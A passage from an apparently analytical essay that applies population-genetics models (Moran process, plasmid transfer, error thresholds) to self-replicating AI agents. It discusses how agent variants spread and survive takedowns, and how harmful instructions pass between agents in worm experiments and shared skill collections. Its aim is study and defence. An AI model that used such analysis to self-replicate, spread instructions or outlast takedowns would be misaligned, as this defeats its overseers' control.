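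### The Moran process on a network

Biologists usually study this question with the Moran process, which Patrick Moran proposed in 1958. The population has a fixed number of agents, N. At each step, one agent makes a copy, which replaces another agent chosen at random. A variant with relative fitness r (equal to 1 + s) is r times as likely as a resident to make the copy. N steps count as one generation.

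However many variant agents there are, the next change in their number is r times as likely to be an increase as a decrease. If hᵢ is the chance of takeover from i variant agents, it follows that

hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ = (hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁)/r.

Each extra agent adds 1/r times as much to the chance as the one before. The additions must sum to 1 by the time all N agents carry the variant, so a single agent's chance is

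h₁ = 1/(1 + 1/r + … + 1/rᴺ⁻¹) = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/rᴺ).

For r = 1.1 and 100 agents, this is 9.1%.

*Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs* (Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak, 2005) models a population as a network in which a copy can replace only a neighbor of its parent. A node's "temperature" is how often copies from neighboring nodes replace the agent there. Under the paper's isothermal theorem, if every node has the same temperature, a variant's fixation probability is the same as in a well-mixed population. This condition holds for rings, grids that wrap around at the borders, and any other network in which all agents have the same number of neighbors.

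*Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process with both Birth-death and death-Birth* (2024) explains why the positions of the variant agents don't matter in isothermal networks. On any link between a variant and a resident, the variant is r times as likely to overwrite the resident as to be overwritten by it, so the variant's chance of taking over depends only on how many variant agents there are. Lieberman and colleagues also stated the converse, that only isothermal networks match the well-mixed result. *Amplifiers for the Moran Process* (2015) disproved this with a three-node network.

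The theorem does not cover how long a takeover lasts. On a ring, the variant's agents form one unbroken stretch that can grow only at its two ends. With 100 agents and a 10% replication advantage, a takeover needs roughly 1,000 generations on a ring, compared with about 100 in a well-mixed population.

### The star network

A star network has one hub linked to all the other nodes, the leaves, which have no links to one another. To spread from leaf to leaf, a variant must copy itself into the hub and then into another leaf before a resident leaf overwrites the hub. Its fitness advantage helps at both steps, so in a large star a relative fitness of r has the effect of r². A 10% advantage then works like a 21% advantage, and the chance of takeover rises from 9.1% to 17.4% in a large star, or to 17.0% in a star with 100 nodes.

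Biologists call a network an amplifier of selection if it helps fitter variants and hinders less fit ones, and a suppressor if it does the opposite. Lieberman and colleagues described networks called "super-stars" that would make takeover almost certain for any fitter variant in a large enough population. *On the fixation probability of superstars* later disproved their exact formula, but not the general idea.

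The star amplifies selection only under birth-death updating, in which an agent copies itself first and the copy then overwrites a neighbor. Under death-birth updating, a random agent disappears first, and its neighbors compete to fill the vacancy with chances proportional to their fitness. The table shows the chance of takeover under each rule for a variant with a 10% fitness advantage among 100 agents.

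| Order of events | Well mixed | Star, random start | Star, start at the hub | Star, start at a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | 9.1% | 17% | 0.2% | 17% |
| Death-birth | 9.0% | 1.1% | 52% | 0.6% |

Under birth-death updating, the hub is a bad place for a variant to start, because the 99 leaves keep copying into it and usually overwrite the variant before it can copy itself. Under death-birth updating, the hub is the best place to start, because the agent there fills every vacancy among the leaves until it happens to be removed itself. The variant's success then depends mostly on whether it occupies the hub and hardly at all on its fitness.

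Even under birth-death updating, the 17% chance of takeover applies only to variants that arise in a random running agent, for instance when an agent edits its own instructions. If a variant arises during copying, it appears in the new copy, which lands on the hub 99 times out of 100, and the chance of takeover is about 0.4%. *Population structure determines the tradeoff between fixation probability and fixation time* (Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2019) found that no network of eight nodes amplifies selection when variants arise during copying.

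### Which order fits AI agents?

Birth-death updating describes agents that disappear only when another agent evicts them. When a takedown or crash frees a machine without an eviction, the process is closer to death-birth updating. A real population could have both processes.

Dew and Overton (2025), in *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory*, modeled the mixture and found that a large star suppresses selection once the background death rate exceeds about 1/√N times the resident's birth rate. For 100 agents, the threshold is one death for every ten copies made. In the earlier example of copying attempts, the resident made 0.2 working copies a day and had a removal rate of 0.1, or 0.5 removals per copy. At that ratio, under their formula for very large stars, the chance of takeover for a variant with a 10% edge falls from 9.1% to about 3%. A star of AI agents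 would therefore probably hold back fitter variants unless takedowns and crashes are very rare.

The same reversal occurs in less regular networks. Hindersin and Traulsen (2015), in *Most Undirected Random Graphs Are Amplifiers of Selection for Birth-Death Dynamics*, generated random networks of up to 14 nodes. Almost all amplified selection under birth-death updating, and almost all suppressed it under death-birth updating, where the search found no amplifiers. Death-birth amplifiers are rare but do exist, and the 2024 paper on amplifiers describes some networks that amplify selection under both rules. Most random networks change the fixation probability only slightly, so the star is an extreme case.

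Death-birth updating also limits the isothermal theorem. Kaveh, Komarova and Kohandel (2014), in *The duality of spatial death-birth and birth-death processes*, proved that the theorem then holds only for variants that differ from residents in death rate but not birth rate. On a ring of 100 agents, a variant that copies 10% faster has an 8.7% chance of takeover, compared with 9.0% in a well-mixed population. *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating* (2019) shows that the difference becomes negligible when the variant's advantage is small.

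Links that carry copies in only one direction can remove the effect of selection. For example, if a company starts all its agents from one central template and regularly restarts them from it, a variant that arises on a worker machine disappears at the next restart, however fit it is, unless someone adds the change to the template. Lieberman and colleagues call such a network "one-rooted". In a one-rooted network of 100 nodes, a variant that is equally likely to arise at any node has exactly a 1% chance of takeover, whatever its fitness. With two or more separate roots, no variant can take over the whole network.

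### Better odds usually take longer

Tkadlec and colleagues show that a large star network slows takeover by a factor of about N, the number of agents, because the leaves change only when the hub makes a copy, roughly once in N steps. For a variant with a 10% advantage among 100 agents, takeover time rises from about 100 generations to several thousand. They also prove that, in large populations, no amplifier substantially shortens the time until either the variant or the resident is eliminated, compared with a well-mixed population.

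Whether the better odds are worth the delay depends on how often useful variants arise. With 100 agents and a 10% edge, the star produced takeovers at a higher rate than the well-mixed population only when such variants were very rare, below about three per million agents per generation. Above one per thousand, the well-mixed population was faster. In between, the best networks had a small group of hubs, each linked to every leaf. In large populations, these networks give nearly the star's odds with much less delay.

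*Exploring and mapping the universe of evolutionary graphs* found the same trade-off across all networks of ten nodes, with some exceptions. Two stars joined together gave almost the same odds as a single star with two hubs but took much longer. *Absorption and fixation times for evolutionary processes on graphs* (2026) proves that on any network the time to fixation falls as the variant's fitness rises, once that fitness is high enough. Below that level, a larger advantage doesn't necessarily shorten the time.

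### Hosts as islands

A cloud account or company network may hold many agents that mix freely, while few copies move between accounts or networks. Geneticists call such groups islands. In 1970 Takeo Maruyama showed that dividing a population into islands doesn't change a variant's fixation probability, as long as migration is symmetric and no island dies out.

The derivation of Kimura's formula shows why dividing a population into islands slows a takeover without changing the fixation probability. If xₖ is the variant's share on island k, selection raises its overall share by s times the average of xₖ(1 − xₖ) per generation. Drift changes the overall share randomly, with a variance of 1/N times the same average. Each island tends toward a single variant, which lowers the average and slows selection and drift by the same factor. The fixation probability depends only on the ratio of selection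 to drift, so it stays the same.

This balance fails when whole islands die out and new agents refill them, as when a provider closes an account and a surviving agent opens another. Barton (1993), in *The probability of fixation of a favoured allele in a subdivided population*, derived the effect. Let each island hold n agents, let m be the fraction of copies that migrate, and let λ be the chance per generation that an island dies out. If both are small and a single agent refills each empty island, the fixation probability is

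p = 2s / [1 + (λ/m)(1 − exp(−2ns))/(2ns)].

The next table applies Barton's results to islands of 20 agents and a variant with a 5% edge.

| Island extinction rate | One founder per new island | Founders from many islands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Equal to the migration rate | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| 10 times the migration rate | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| 100 times the migration rate | 0.2% | 6.6% |

If a single agent refills an island, all the agents there descend from it, so a variant has no residents to outcompete on that island. If the founders come from many islands, they compete as the island fills, and Barton shows that extinction then never cuts a variant's probability of taking over by more than half. Closing whole accounts could therefore do much more to stop useful variants if a single agent starts each replacement.

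Extinction and refilling also make agents more closely related, which lowers the effective population size. According to *Selection in a Subdivided Population With Local Extinction and Recolonization*, harmful variants then become more likely to fix and useful ones less likely. But Barton warns that the fixation probability does not fall by the same factor as the effective size. So estimating drift from changes that don't affect fitness would give the wrong figure for changes that do.

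Unequal migration can also suppress selection. *Frequent asymmetric migrations suppress natural selection in spatially structured populations* proves that when copies move often between islands, no network gives a fitter variant a better chance of taking over than full mixing does. The chance is the same as under full mixing only if every island receives as many migrants as it sends out.

That proof assumes the variant has the same edge everywhere. Fruet, Alexandre and colleagues (2026), in *Environment heterogeneity creates fast amplifiers of natural selection in graph-structured populations*, let the edge differ between islands. If the edge is largest on the islands that send out the most migrants, the network can both amplify selection and speed up takeover. In one example, five islands stood in a row, migration was 1.5 times as strong to the right as to the left, and the variant had an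 edge only on the leftmost island. The variant did better than in a well-mixed population with the same average edge.

### Bacteria on star networks

Experiments with bacteria provide some evidence that a star can help a useful mutation spread. In *Experimental evidence that network topology can accelerate the spread of beneficial mutations*, Chakraborty, Nemzer and Kassen (2023) tracked one useful mutation through different networks and found that it spread faster through stars when migration was rare. But *Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs* modeled the experiment's daily cycle of growth and dilution and predicted that the star would neither amplify nor suppress selection under those conditions.

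Chakraborty and Kassen (2026), in *Accelerated evolution in networked metapopulations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, let mutations arise naturally. They kept 64 populations in a low dose of an antibiotic for about 100 generations. Each population was divided into four parts that exchanged cells either through a hub or all together. The smaller populations with a hub adapted up to 1.5 times as fast as those without one, but the network made no difference in the larger populations.

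The result was clear for the density the bacteria reached (p < 0.01) and borderline for their growth rate (p = 0.06). Chakraborty and Kassen suggest that the hub collects rare useful mutations and passes them on, and that fewer mutations compete at once in a star. Neither standard theory fits well, because the Wright-Fisher model predicts no benefit from a star and the Moran process predicts a long delay. Even the "small" populations had an effective size of around 100,000 cells, so the experiment provides little evidence about populations of a few dozen agents.

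### A few strong machines

In the worm that Guan and colleagues built, copies on machines without a GPU depend on a model running elsewhere. Such a population has two networks, one through which agents copy themselves and one that connects them to the models they use for reasoning. A variant may spread through either.

Suppose that 1,000 agents rely on ten GPU machines, 100 to each. Each agent can separately carry a change in its instructions, but only the ten machines can carry a change in the model's weights. The drift threshold is therefore about 10% for a change in weights, instead of 0.1% for a change in instructions. By Kimura's formula, new weights that start on one machine have a 15% chance of taking over if they have a 5% edge, 10% if they have no edge, and 6% if they have a 5% handicap.

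A change in the weights also reaches 100 agents at once, without any of them making a copy. Selection on weights is therefore weak relative to chance, but the population's behavior can change in large jumps.

The result of Fruet and colleagues suggests that the network could instead amplify a variant's advantage if strong machines, such as those with GPUs, send out most of the copies and the variant has its largest advantage on them. The variant might, for example, make better use of the processor. Nobody has tested this with AI agents.

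### Empty machines and expansion fronts

In the Moran process, every node always holds one agent, so each copy replaces another agent. This assumption fails when a population is spreading into empty machines, because the population grows and a variant can multiply without displacing anyone. If agents never evict each other, an agent on a leaf of a star cannot replace the one at the hub, and the star no longer amplifies selection under birth-death updating. The network may also change, because an agent that obtains a new password adds a link.

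When agents can copy themselves only to nearby machines, their position matters more than in a full network. Only agents at the edge of the occupied area can reach new machines, so their descendants fill the next area, and the agents behind them contribute almost nothing. Because so few agents lead the expansion, drift is strong at the front even when the whole population is large. A variant at the front can therefore reach a high share without any advantage, which biologists call gene surfing. For example, when a bacterial colony grows from a mixture of two equally fit strains with different colors, its edge soon separates into single-color sectors.

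Suppose agents spread along a row of 100 company networks, each with room for 1,000 agents, and five agents from each network found the population in the next. If one of the first five founders carries a variant with no replication advantage, the variant has a 20% chance of eventually taking over the front of the spread. When it does, the takeover takes about nine moves on average, and every later network contains only that variant. It ends up with around 90% of the 100,000 agents by luck alone. In a well-mixed population that grew from the same five founders, its share would probably stay much closer to 20%.

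Selection still acts while each network fills up. Growing from five agents to 1,000 takes nearly eight doublings, so even a 1% handicap lowers the variant's odds by about 7% per network. The variant still has roughly a 14% chance of taking over the front. If it does, an observer who saw only the final shares could easily mistake this slightly disadvantaged variant for a highly successful one.

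## What changes when code passes between lineages?

So far we have assumed that a variant spreads only when its carriers copy themselves. But agents can also pass code or instructions to agents that are already running, as when one agent posts a script and another installs it. Passing heritable material between agents that are not parent and copy is called horizontal transfer. It can spread code that harms its carriers, and it can spread a useful trait through a population with little change in which lineages are common.

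Biologists know transfer between lineages best from plasmids, small DNA molecules that bacteria carry in addition to their chromosomes. A cell passes its plasmids to its daughters when it divides, and many plasmids can also cross into a neighboring cell through direct contact (conjugation). Plasmids are probably the main route by which antibiotic resistance spreads among the bacteria that matter in hospitals, according to *Mathematical Models of Plasmid Population Dynamics* (Hernández-Beltrán, San Millán and colleagues, 2021).

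### When can a harmful element spread?

In 1977 Frank Stewart and Bruce Levin worked out when a plasmid that slows its host's growth can still spread. Their model assumes mass action, where cells meet at random, like molecules in a stirred flask, so the number of transfers is proportional to the number of carriers times the number of non-carriers.

The same model works for agents. Call any piece of code or text that can pass between agents an element. Let C be the number of agents that carry it and R the number that don't. Non-carriers increase at a rate g per day. Carriers increase at g − c, where c is the cost of the element, and they lose the element at a rate ℓ. If γ is the transfer rate for each pair of agents, then

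dC/dt = (g − c − ℓ)C + γRC

dR/dt = gR + ℓC − γRC.

While the element is rare, R is almost the whole population, N, so carriers increase at a rate of g − c − ℓ + γN and non-carriers at about g. The carriers' share therefore rises if

γN > c + ℓ.

The left side is the number of transfers per carrier per day when nearly every other agent lacks the element. If the element lowers its carriers' daily growth rate by 5 percentage points and 1% of carriers lose it each day, it spreads when 100 carriers together make more than six transfers a day. *Modeling the ecology of parasitic plasmids* (Lopez, Donia and Wingreen, 2021) derives an equivalent condition for bacteria that share a limited supply of nutrients.

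As the element spreads, carriers meet fewer agents without it. In a population of steady size, the carriers' share levels off at 1 − ℓ/(γN − c). The next table uses the same assumed cost of 5% and loss of 1%.

| Transfers per 100 carriers per day, while rare | Growth in carriers, while rare | Final share of carriers | Time from 0.1% to half the final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1% per day | 0 | – |
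| 7 | 1% per day | 50% | 621 days |
| 10 | 4% per day | 80% | 167 days |
| 25 | 19% per day | 95% | 36 days |

Because γN depends on population size, a plasmid has more trouble invading a small population. At ten transfers per 100 carriers, a takedown that removed more than 40% of agents would push the rate below six and reverse the spread until the population recovered. A message board could remove this protection if each agent reads a fixed number of posts a day, because transfers per carrier would then depend on the share of agents that lack the element, not on the total number of agents.

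A skill (a file that tells an agent how to do a task) in a public collection can also outlast every agent that used it. Lopez and colleagues model something similar in bacteria that pick up loose plasmids from dead cells. In their model, if each dead cell releases less than one usable plasmid on average, under some conditions the plasmid can't invade while rare but persists once common. If skills behave the same way, a large release could establish a skill that a small release could not, and removing enough copies could eliminate it permanently.

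### The code's fitness and the agent's fitness

Let b be the difference an element makes to its carrier's own growth rate. While the element is rare, carriers gain on non-carriers at a rate of

b + γN − ℓ.

Only b affects how well the carrier's own lineage does. In the 10-transfer row of the table, b is −5% per day, yet the element gains 4% per day. A second version with a b of −10% that transfers 20 times per 100 carriers would gain 9%, so the more harmful version would spread faster. An instruction that has agents recommend it to other agents could spread this way without causing anyone to start a new agent.

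An experiment with soil bacteria separated the two kinds of fitness. Stevenson, Hall and colleagues (2017), in *Gene mobility promotes the spread of resistance in bacterial populations*, put a gene for mercury resistance either on the chromosome or on a plasmid. The chromosomal gene became more common only when mercury was present, but the plasmid gene reached fixation with or without it. When mercury was present, the plasmid gene spread mainly because resistant cells outgrew the others. It spread mainly by transfer when there was no mercury and the gene was useless to the cell.

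Harmful elements can also accumulate. Lopez and colleagues point out that a cell carrying one highly infectious plasmid can still receive a second, under conditions almost as favorable as they were for the first. If each element cuts growth by 5%, 14 of them together cut it by half. They propose that competition between separate populations stops this accumulation, because heavily burdened populations lose to others. Their model best fits the numbers of plasmids in 17,725 bacterial genomes when plasmids in the model reduce each other's harm to the cell or help each other invade, which is indirect evidence for parasitic plasmids.

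Hosts that can't receive the element also limit it. *Do plasmid-dependent phages enable the survival of costly plasmids?* simulates a plasmid that halves its host's growth rate but spreads quickly by conjugation. The plasmid dominates the susceptible cells until an immune competitor arrives, and it nearly always dies out soon afterwards because its hosts grow too slowly to compete.

Agents that ignore outside instructions would be immune in the same sense. In the 10-transfer example, 80% of agents end up with an element that slows their growth by 5% a day, so an immune variant would initially outgrow the average agent by about 4% a day. Once immune agents made up about 40% of the population, carriers would find too few recipients, and the element would decline towards extinction, taking the immune variant's advantage with it.

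That calculation assumes immunity has no downside. Levin (2010), in *Nasty Viruses, Costly Plasmids, Population Dynamics*, modeled CRISPR, a bacterial defense against foreign DNA, in cells that otherwise grew more slowly than their competitors. CRISPR gave these cells only a weak advantage over competitors burdened with plasmids, and only under fairly narrow conditions. An agent that refuses all outside code would also miss useful code.

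### Can useful genes keep a plasmid going?

If a harmful plasmid transfers too slowly to sustain itself, carrying a useful gene can't save it indefinitely in a single population, even if the gene is useful only some of the time. Bergstrom, Lipsitch and Levin (2000) proved this in *Natural selection, infectious transfer, and the existence conditions for bacterial plasmids*. A cell with the gene on its chromosome gets the same benefit without the burden of carrying the plasmid or the risk of losing it. The benefit therefore cancels out, and the plasmid again needs γN > c + ℓ to persist.

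Bergstrom and colleagues also found two exceptions to their result, mostly by simulation. A plasmid can last if it moves genes back and forth between strains that don't compete. It can also last if fitter strains keep arriving, because transfer carries locally useful genes into the newcomers before the old strains disappear. Levin and Bergstrom describe this second case in *Bacteria are different*.

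Among agents, the lineage that is spreading might be one that runs a new language model. A skill stored in a text file can move to the new model, but a skill trained into the old model's weights goes out of use with that model. If new models arrived every few months, selection could favor skills in text files even if skills in weights worked slightly better.

Levin and Bergstrom thought that real plasmids almost certainly transfer too slowly to survive as parasites. Later measurements contradict this for some plasmids. Lopatkin, Meredith and colleagues compared two versions of a plasmid in *E. coli*, one of which could not transfer (*Persistence and reversal of plasmid-mediated antibiotic resistance*, 2017). Cells without the plasmid grew about 2% faster. After two weeks without antibiotics, the version that could not transfer had disappeared, while the other had come to dominate. The version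 that could transfer did so at a rate of about 0.01 per hour, five times the threshold of 0.002 that the team had calculated for persistence.

Lopatkin and colleagues then tested nine plasmids that could transfer, and all of them persisted for the 14 to 20 days of the experiment. Five were neutral or slightly helpful, so their persistence is weak evidence that transfer can sustain a burdensome plasmid. The strongest evidence comes from a plasmid called PCU1, which persisted even though cells without it grew about three times as fast.

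The same study shows that a measured transfer rate can mislead. Cells taken from a culture that had stopped growing transferred the plasmid almost 10,000 times more slowly than growing cells. Someone who had measured only cells from the non-growing culture would have wrongly predicted that the plasmid would die out. Agents might likewise exchange far more code while working on a shared project than while idle.

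Transfer isn't the only reason plasmids persist, since almost half of them can't transfer. San Millan, Peña-Miller and colleagues (2014) found that bacteria evolved mutations that removed the burden of carrying one such plasmid (*Positive selection and compensatory adaptation interact to stabilize non-transmissible plasmids*). The plasmid still needed occasional antibiotic treatment to persist, because some cells kept losing it. Carrying a gene on the chromosome instead may also reduce the burden less than the proof suggests. In 13 strains carrying the plasmid pOXA-48, the resistance gene itself caused most of the burden (*Invasive plasmids as ecosystem engineers*), and a gene like that might be just as burdensome on the chromosome.

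Whether an element persists in one host species can also depend on which other species are present. *Ecological dynamics of plasmid transfer and persistence in microbial communities* describes soil experiments in which one species kept a fitness-reducing plasmid through conjugation, while another lost it when grown alone. The first species can keep reinfecting the second. Similarly, a type of agent that shares code heavily might maintain an element in other types that would otherwise soon lose it.

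### A trait can take over without its lineage

When a variant spreads only from parent to copy, its founder's lineage takes over along with it. If code can also pass between lineages, the variant can take over without the founder's lineage doing so. Suppose that all the agents of one lineage, 1% of the population, carry a skill that raises their growth rate by 5% a day, and that no agent loses it.

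| Transfers per 100 carriers per day, while rare | Time for the skill to go from 1% to 99% | Final share of the founding lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 184 days | 100% |
| 5 | 92 days | 10% |
| 50 | 17 days | 1.5% |

The founding lineage gains share only while other agents lack the skill. Its final share is x₀ raised to the power γN/(b + γN), where x₀ is its starting share. With fast transfer, the skill becomes universal in 17 days and the population's family tree barely changes. An observer who tracked only ancestry, or only which model each agent runs, would miss the change. By then, a takedown aimed at the founding lineage would miss nearly all the carriers, because they would belong to other lineages.

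Hospital records show plasmids spreading this way. *Plasmid conjugation drives within–patient plasmid diversity* examined the plasmid pOXA-48 in 115 patients. In 85 of them, at least two different bacterial hosts carried identical copies. The patients could have picked up each host separately, already carrying the plasmid, but transfer inside the patient is the simpler explanation for so many exact matches.

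### Clonal interference and recombination

Transfer also matters when several useful changes are spreading at once. Suppose variant A has a 5% edge per generation and starts at 1% of the population, while variant B has a 10% edge and starts at 0.1% in another lineage. With no transfer, A rises to about 15% after 72 generations. By then B is so common that the average agent is as fit as A, so A starts to decline. It falls below 1% by generation 150, even though it is still fitter than the original resident.

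Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski analyzed this process, clonal interference, in 1998. They showed that the mutations that reach fixation tend to have larger advantages when the population is larger or useful mutations are more frequent. Many smaller improvements arise but are lost.

A losing lineage can also pick up a second useful mutation and overtake the leader. Michael Desai and Daniel Fisher included this in 2007. If every useful mutation has the same advantage s and arises in a fraction U of copies, the number that a large population accumulates per generation is roughly

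s[2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] / [ln(s/U)]².

In the earlier example of a million agents (s = 5%, one useful change per million copies), a lasting variant arose every 10 generations on average. Under Desai and Fisher's formula, the population accumulates only about one useful change per 216 generations. With ten million agents, it would accumulate one per 152 generations, so ten times as many agents would adapt 1.4 times as fast.

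Recombination, the mixing of heritable material from different lineages, can recover much of this loss. An agent with both A and B would have an edge of 1.05 × 1.10 − 1, or 15.5%, if the benefits multiply. Without transfer, one change has to arise again inside the other's lineage. In a population of a million, if each change arises once per million copies, that happens about once every two generations when A is at its peak. If one agent in 10,000 adopted a useful change from a random other agent each generation, about 12 agents per generation would gain both changes that way.

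Even rare transfer can have a large effect. Levin and Bergstrom estimate that in most natural bacterial populations, a given chromosomal gene is replaced by a relative's version no more often than it mutates. They argue that the rate matters less than the range of possible donors, because a transferred gene, unlike a random mutation, may already have proved useful elsewhere.

Mixing also breaks up combinations that work. Levin and Bergstrom note that frequent recombination soon separates a harmful gene from a mutation that compensates for it. Similarly, an agent could receive a workaround without the bug that makes it useful, or two instructions that are useful separately but contradict each other. Unlike a bacterium, though, an agent can read both instructions before combining them.

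### Transfer among AI agents

OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI agents, stores much of what distinguishes one agent from another as plain text. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that each agent reads a file describing its personality and values at the start of every session. Text added to that file can therefore keep affecting the agent's behavior in later sessions.

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay, considers agents that spread by copying their text files and rent or borrow the model that runs them. The files total about 50 KB, probably less than a millionth the size of a large model's weights. The essay predicts that such agents would have no sharp boundaries between "species" and could "promiscuously split and combine". A commenter added that agents might deliberately merge with, or borrow from, quite distant relatives. Both are predictions, but they follow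 fairly directly from the format, since adding a paragraph to a text file is much easier than moving a gene between species.

The route code takes between agents matters as much as its format. Direct messages between agents come closest to conjugation. Mass action is a poor model for a memory store that 100 agents read, because one new entry can reach all of them at once, and deleting it can remove it from all of them unless they have saved it elsewhere.

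Instructions can cross between different kinds of agents. In a controlled test in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026), harmful text passed through three hops across different agent frameworks. Nobody had to intervene after the first exposure or adapt the text to each framework. This was horizontal transfer, because existing agents took on new instructions, whereas the worm that Guan and colleagues built installed new copies.

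Three hops show that transfer is possible, but not that an element would keep spreading. Zha and Wang designed their text to survive being passed between agents, whereas an ordinary note or skill might not. They observe that agents often summarize or paraphrase messages before forwarding them, which can remove the part that causes further spread. In the plasmid model, this would lower γ. Zha and Wang also propose a defense that keeps outside text from returning later as a trusted instruction, and prove that it blocks this kind of spread if its rules are enforced everywhere.

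Outside the laboratory, agents have had extensive contact, but transfer between them is hard to establish. Moltbook, a message board for OpenClaw agents, launched in early 2026. By the end of its launch week, users had directed over a million agents to open accounts, according to *Agents Unleashed*. *Personality Self-Replicators* cautions that people faked or heavily prompted some of the posts, and that it was hard to tell which. An account also provides only an opportunity for transfer. A post counts as transfer only if it makes a lasting change to another agent's files or memory.

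The essay also cites ClawHavoc as a major real-world example of the risk from shared skills. Harmful skills in a public collection can reach many agents even if one person uploads them all. The invasion condition depends on how often agents that have a skill cause others to adopt it, not on how many agents the skill reaches.

No published study appears to have measured that number in a free-living population of AI agents, or the replication disadvantage and loss rate it would have to exceed. The transfer rates given here for bacteria are measured, but those for agents are all assumed. Lopatkin and colleagues' comparison would be a good design for measuring these quantities in agents. Researchers would give two groups the same instruction, prevent one group from passing it on, and track the share of agents carrying it in each.

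## How many copying errors can a population bear?

An agent that copies its own files passes them on exactly, but one that writes out its instructions again for each copy will sometimes make a mistake. If mistakes are frequent enough, selection can't keep the best version in the population, even though agents with that version leave the most copies.

### Eigen's error threshold

The chemist Manfred Eigen calculated the limit in 1971, while studying self-copying molecules. Suppose that an agent rewrites L instructions for each copy and gets each one wrong with probability u. The chance that a copy is exact is then

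Q = (1 − u)ᴸ.

Let agents with the best version leave A times as many copies as all the others, and let any error remove the whole advantage without stopping the copy from working. If x is the share of the best version, its share one generation later is

x′ = AQx / (Ax + 1 − x).

While the best version is rare, its share grows by a factor of about AQ per generation. It therefore persists only if

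A(1 − u)ᴸ > 1.

When u is small, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, so the condition becomes roughly Lu < ln A. Lu is the average number of errors per copy, and the error threshold is the point where it equals ln A. Below that threshold, the best version settles at a share of (AQ − 1)/(A − 1), which follows from setting x′ equal to x. The next table assumes 50 instructions and a twofold advantage.

| Error rate per instruction | Exact copies | Final share of the best version |
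|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 56% |
| 1% | 61% | 21% |
| 1.3% | 52% | 4% |
| 1.5% | 47% | 0% |

Doubling the number of instructions halves the error rate per instruction that the best version can tolerate. A larger advantage helps much less, because the tolerable error rate grows only with the logarithm of the advantage. Even a thousandfold advantage allows only about seven errors per copy. A 5% advantage allows about one error in 20 copies, so an agent with 50 instructions must keep its error rate below one in a thousand per instruction.

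Just below the threshold, nearly every agent carries an error, but selection still keeps the population close to the best version. Eigen and Peter Schuster later called such a group of mutants around a favored type a quasispecies. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) describes an experiment in which two biologists isolated an unusually fit virus from a culture and grew it under the same conditions. Its descendants' fitness fell back to that of the original culture, as expected if the isolate was a rare member of a quasispecies.

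Quasispecies theory assumes an infinite population. Wilke (2005) argues in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* that the effects it predicts should also appear in finite populations if the effective population size times the number of mutations per copy is well above one.

### Survival of the flattest

In Eigen's calculation, further errors do no harm to agents that already carry one. Bull and colleagues allow both types to suffer. Type 1 makes w₁ copies and loses a fraction μ₁ of them to errors, while type 2 makes w₂ copies and loses a fraction μ₂. If errors can turn type 1 into type 2 but not the reverse, type 1 persists only if

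w₁(1 − μ₁) > w₂(1 − μ₂).

Each side is the number of intact copies a parent leaves. Eigen's condition is the special case where μ₂ is zero. The next table uses an example from Bull and colleagues. The fast type makes three copies and the slow type makes two, but errors spoil the fast type's copies twice as often.

| Slow type's copies lost | Fast type's copies lost | Intact copies, slow type | Intact copies, fast type |
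|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 25% | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 80% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Once the slow type loses more than 25% of its copies to copying errors, it displaces the fast one. Biologists call this survival of the flattest. They picture fitness as height on a landscape where similar versions lie close together. The fast type is on a steep peak, where a small change greatly reduces fitness, while the slow type is on a plateau, where a small change has little effect.

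Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the effect for a smooth peak of height f and d traits that can vary. If ν is the variance of a mutation's effect on a trait divided by the square of the peak's width, a population on the peak grows by a factor of

f × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

per generation. With ten traits and ν = 0.1, this is only 21% of the peak's height. A peak about three times as wide, with ν = 0.01, gives 61%, so the wider peak wins even if it is little more than a third as high.

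Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) tested the prediction in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, using small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The team then made the two programs in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The slower program won in all 12 cases once the mutation rate was high enough.

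The team had picked the pairs with the largest speed differences, so the slower programs had the most to overcome. According to Wilke's review, later experiments with digital organisms found the same reversal in populations of only 250. In 2005 Wilke knew of no experiment that clearly showed such effects in viruses, but Harris cites one from 2007.

How well agents tolerate copying errors may depend on how they store a skill. A language model can often follow a plain-language instruction that has a wrong word in it, but a wrong character in a program often breaks it. In the simplest self-copying program Hintze tested, which was almost all code, every observed copying error was lethal. If agents had to rewrite a skill from memory for each copy, a slow version in plain language could therefore outlast a faster one in code.

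### Is the threshold real?

The sharp threshold depends on the shape of the fitness landscape. If errors spoil the same fraction of both types' copies (μ₁ = μ₂), the losses cancel, and the better type persists at any error rate the population survives. Bull and colleagues conclude that a threshold requires some types to be more sensitive to mutation than others. They also show that if errors can occasionally recreate the best type, it never disappears completely, so the threshold is no longer strict.

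Wilke goes further and argues that Eigen's threshold can't exist if some mutations are lethal. Dead mutants don't compete, so in a very large population a few individuals always remain on the peak. In *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007) reply that the proof behind this claim relies on a model in which all possible versions lie in a single line and each mutation moves only one step. They studied sequences with many sites, where one copy can contain several errors. Making most mutants lethal created a threshold in a landscape where fitness had declined gradually without one.

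Lethal mutations therefore don't settle the question. Bull and colleagues noted in 2005 that nobody had yet demonstrated an error threshold in an experiment. Comparing intact copies is a safer guide for agents than Lu < ln A, but it requires measuring separately how often errors spoil each variant.

### Extinction through errors

Crossing the error threshold doesn't kill a population, because other types replace the best one. A population dies out when even its best type leaves fewer than one intact copy per generation. Doctors may be able to cause this in viruses with drugs that raise the mutation rate, a treatment called lethal mutagenesis.

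Suppose that each agent makes R copies and each copy receives U harmful errors on average. A fraction e⁻ᵁ of copies then escapes harm, and if all harmful errors are lethal, the population shrinks when

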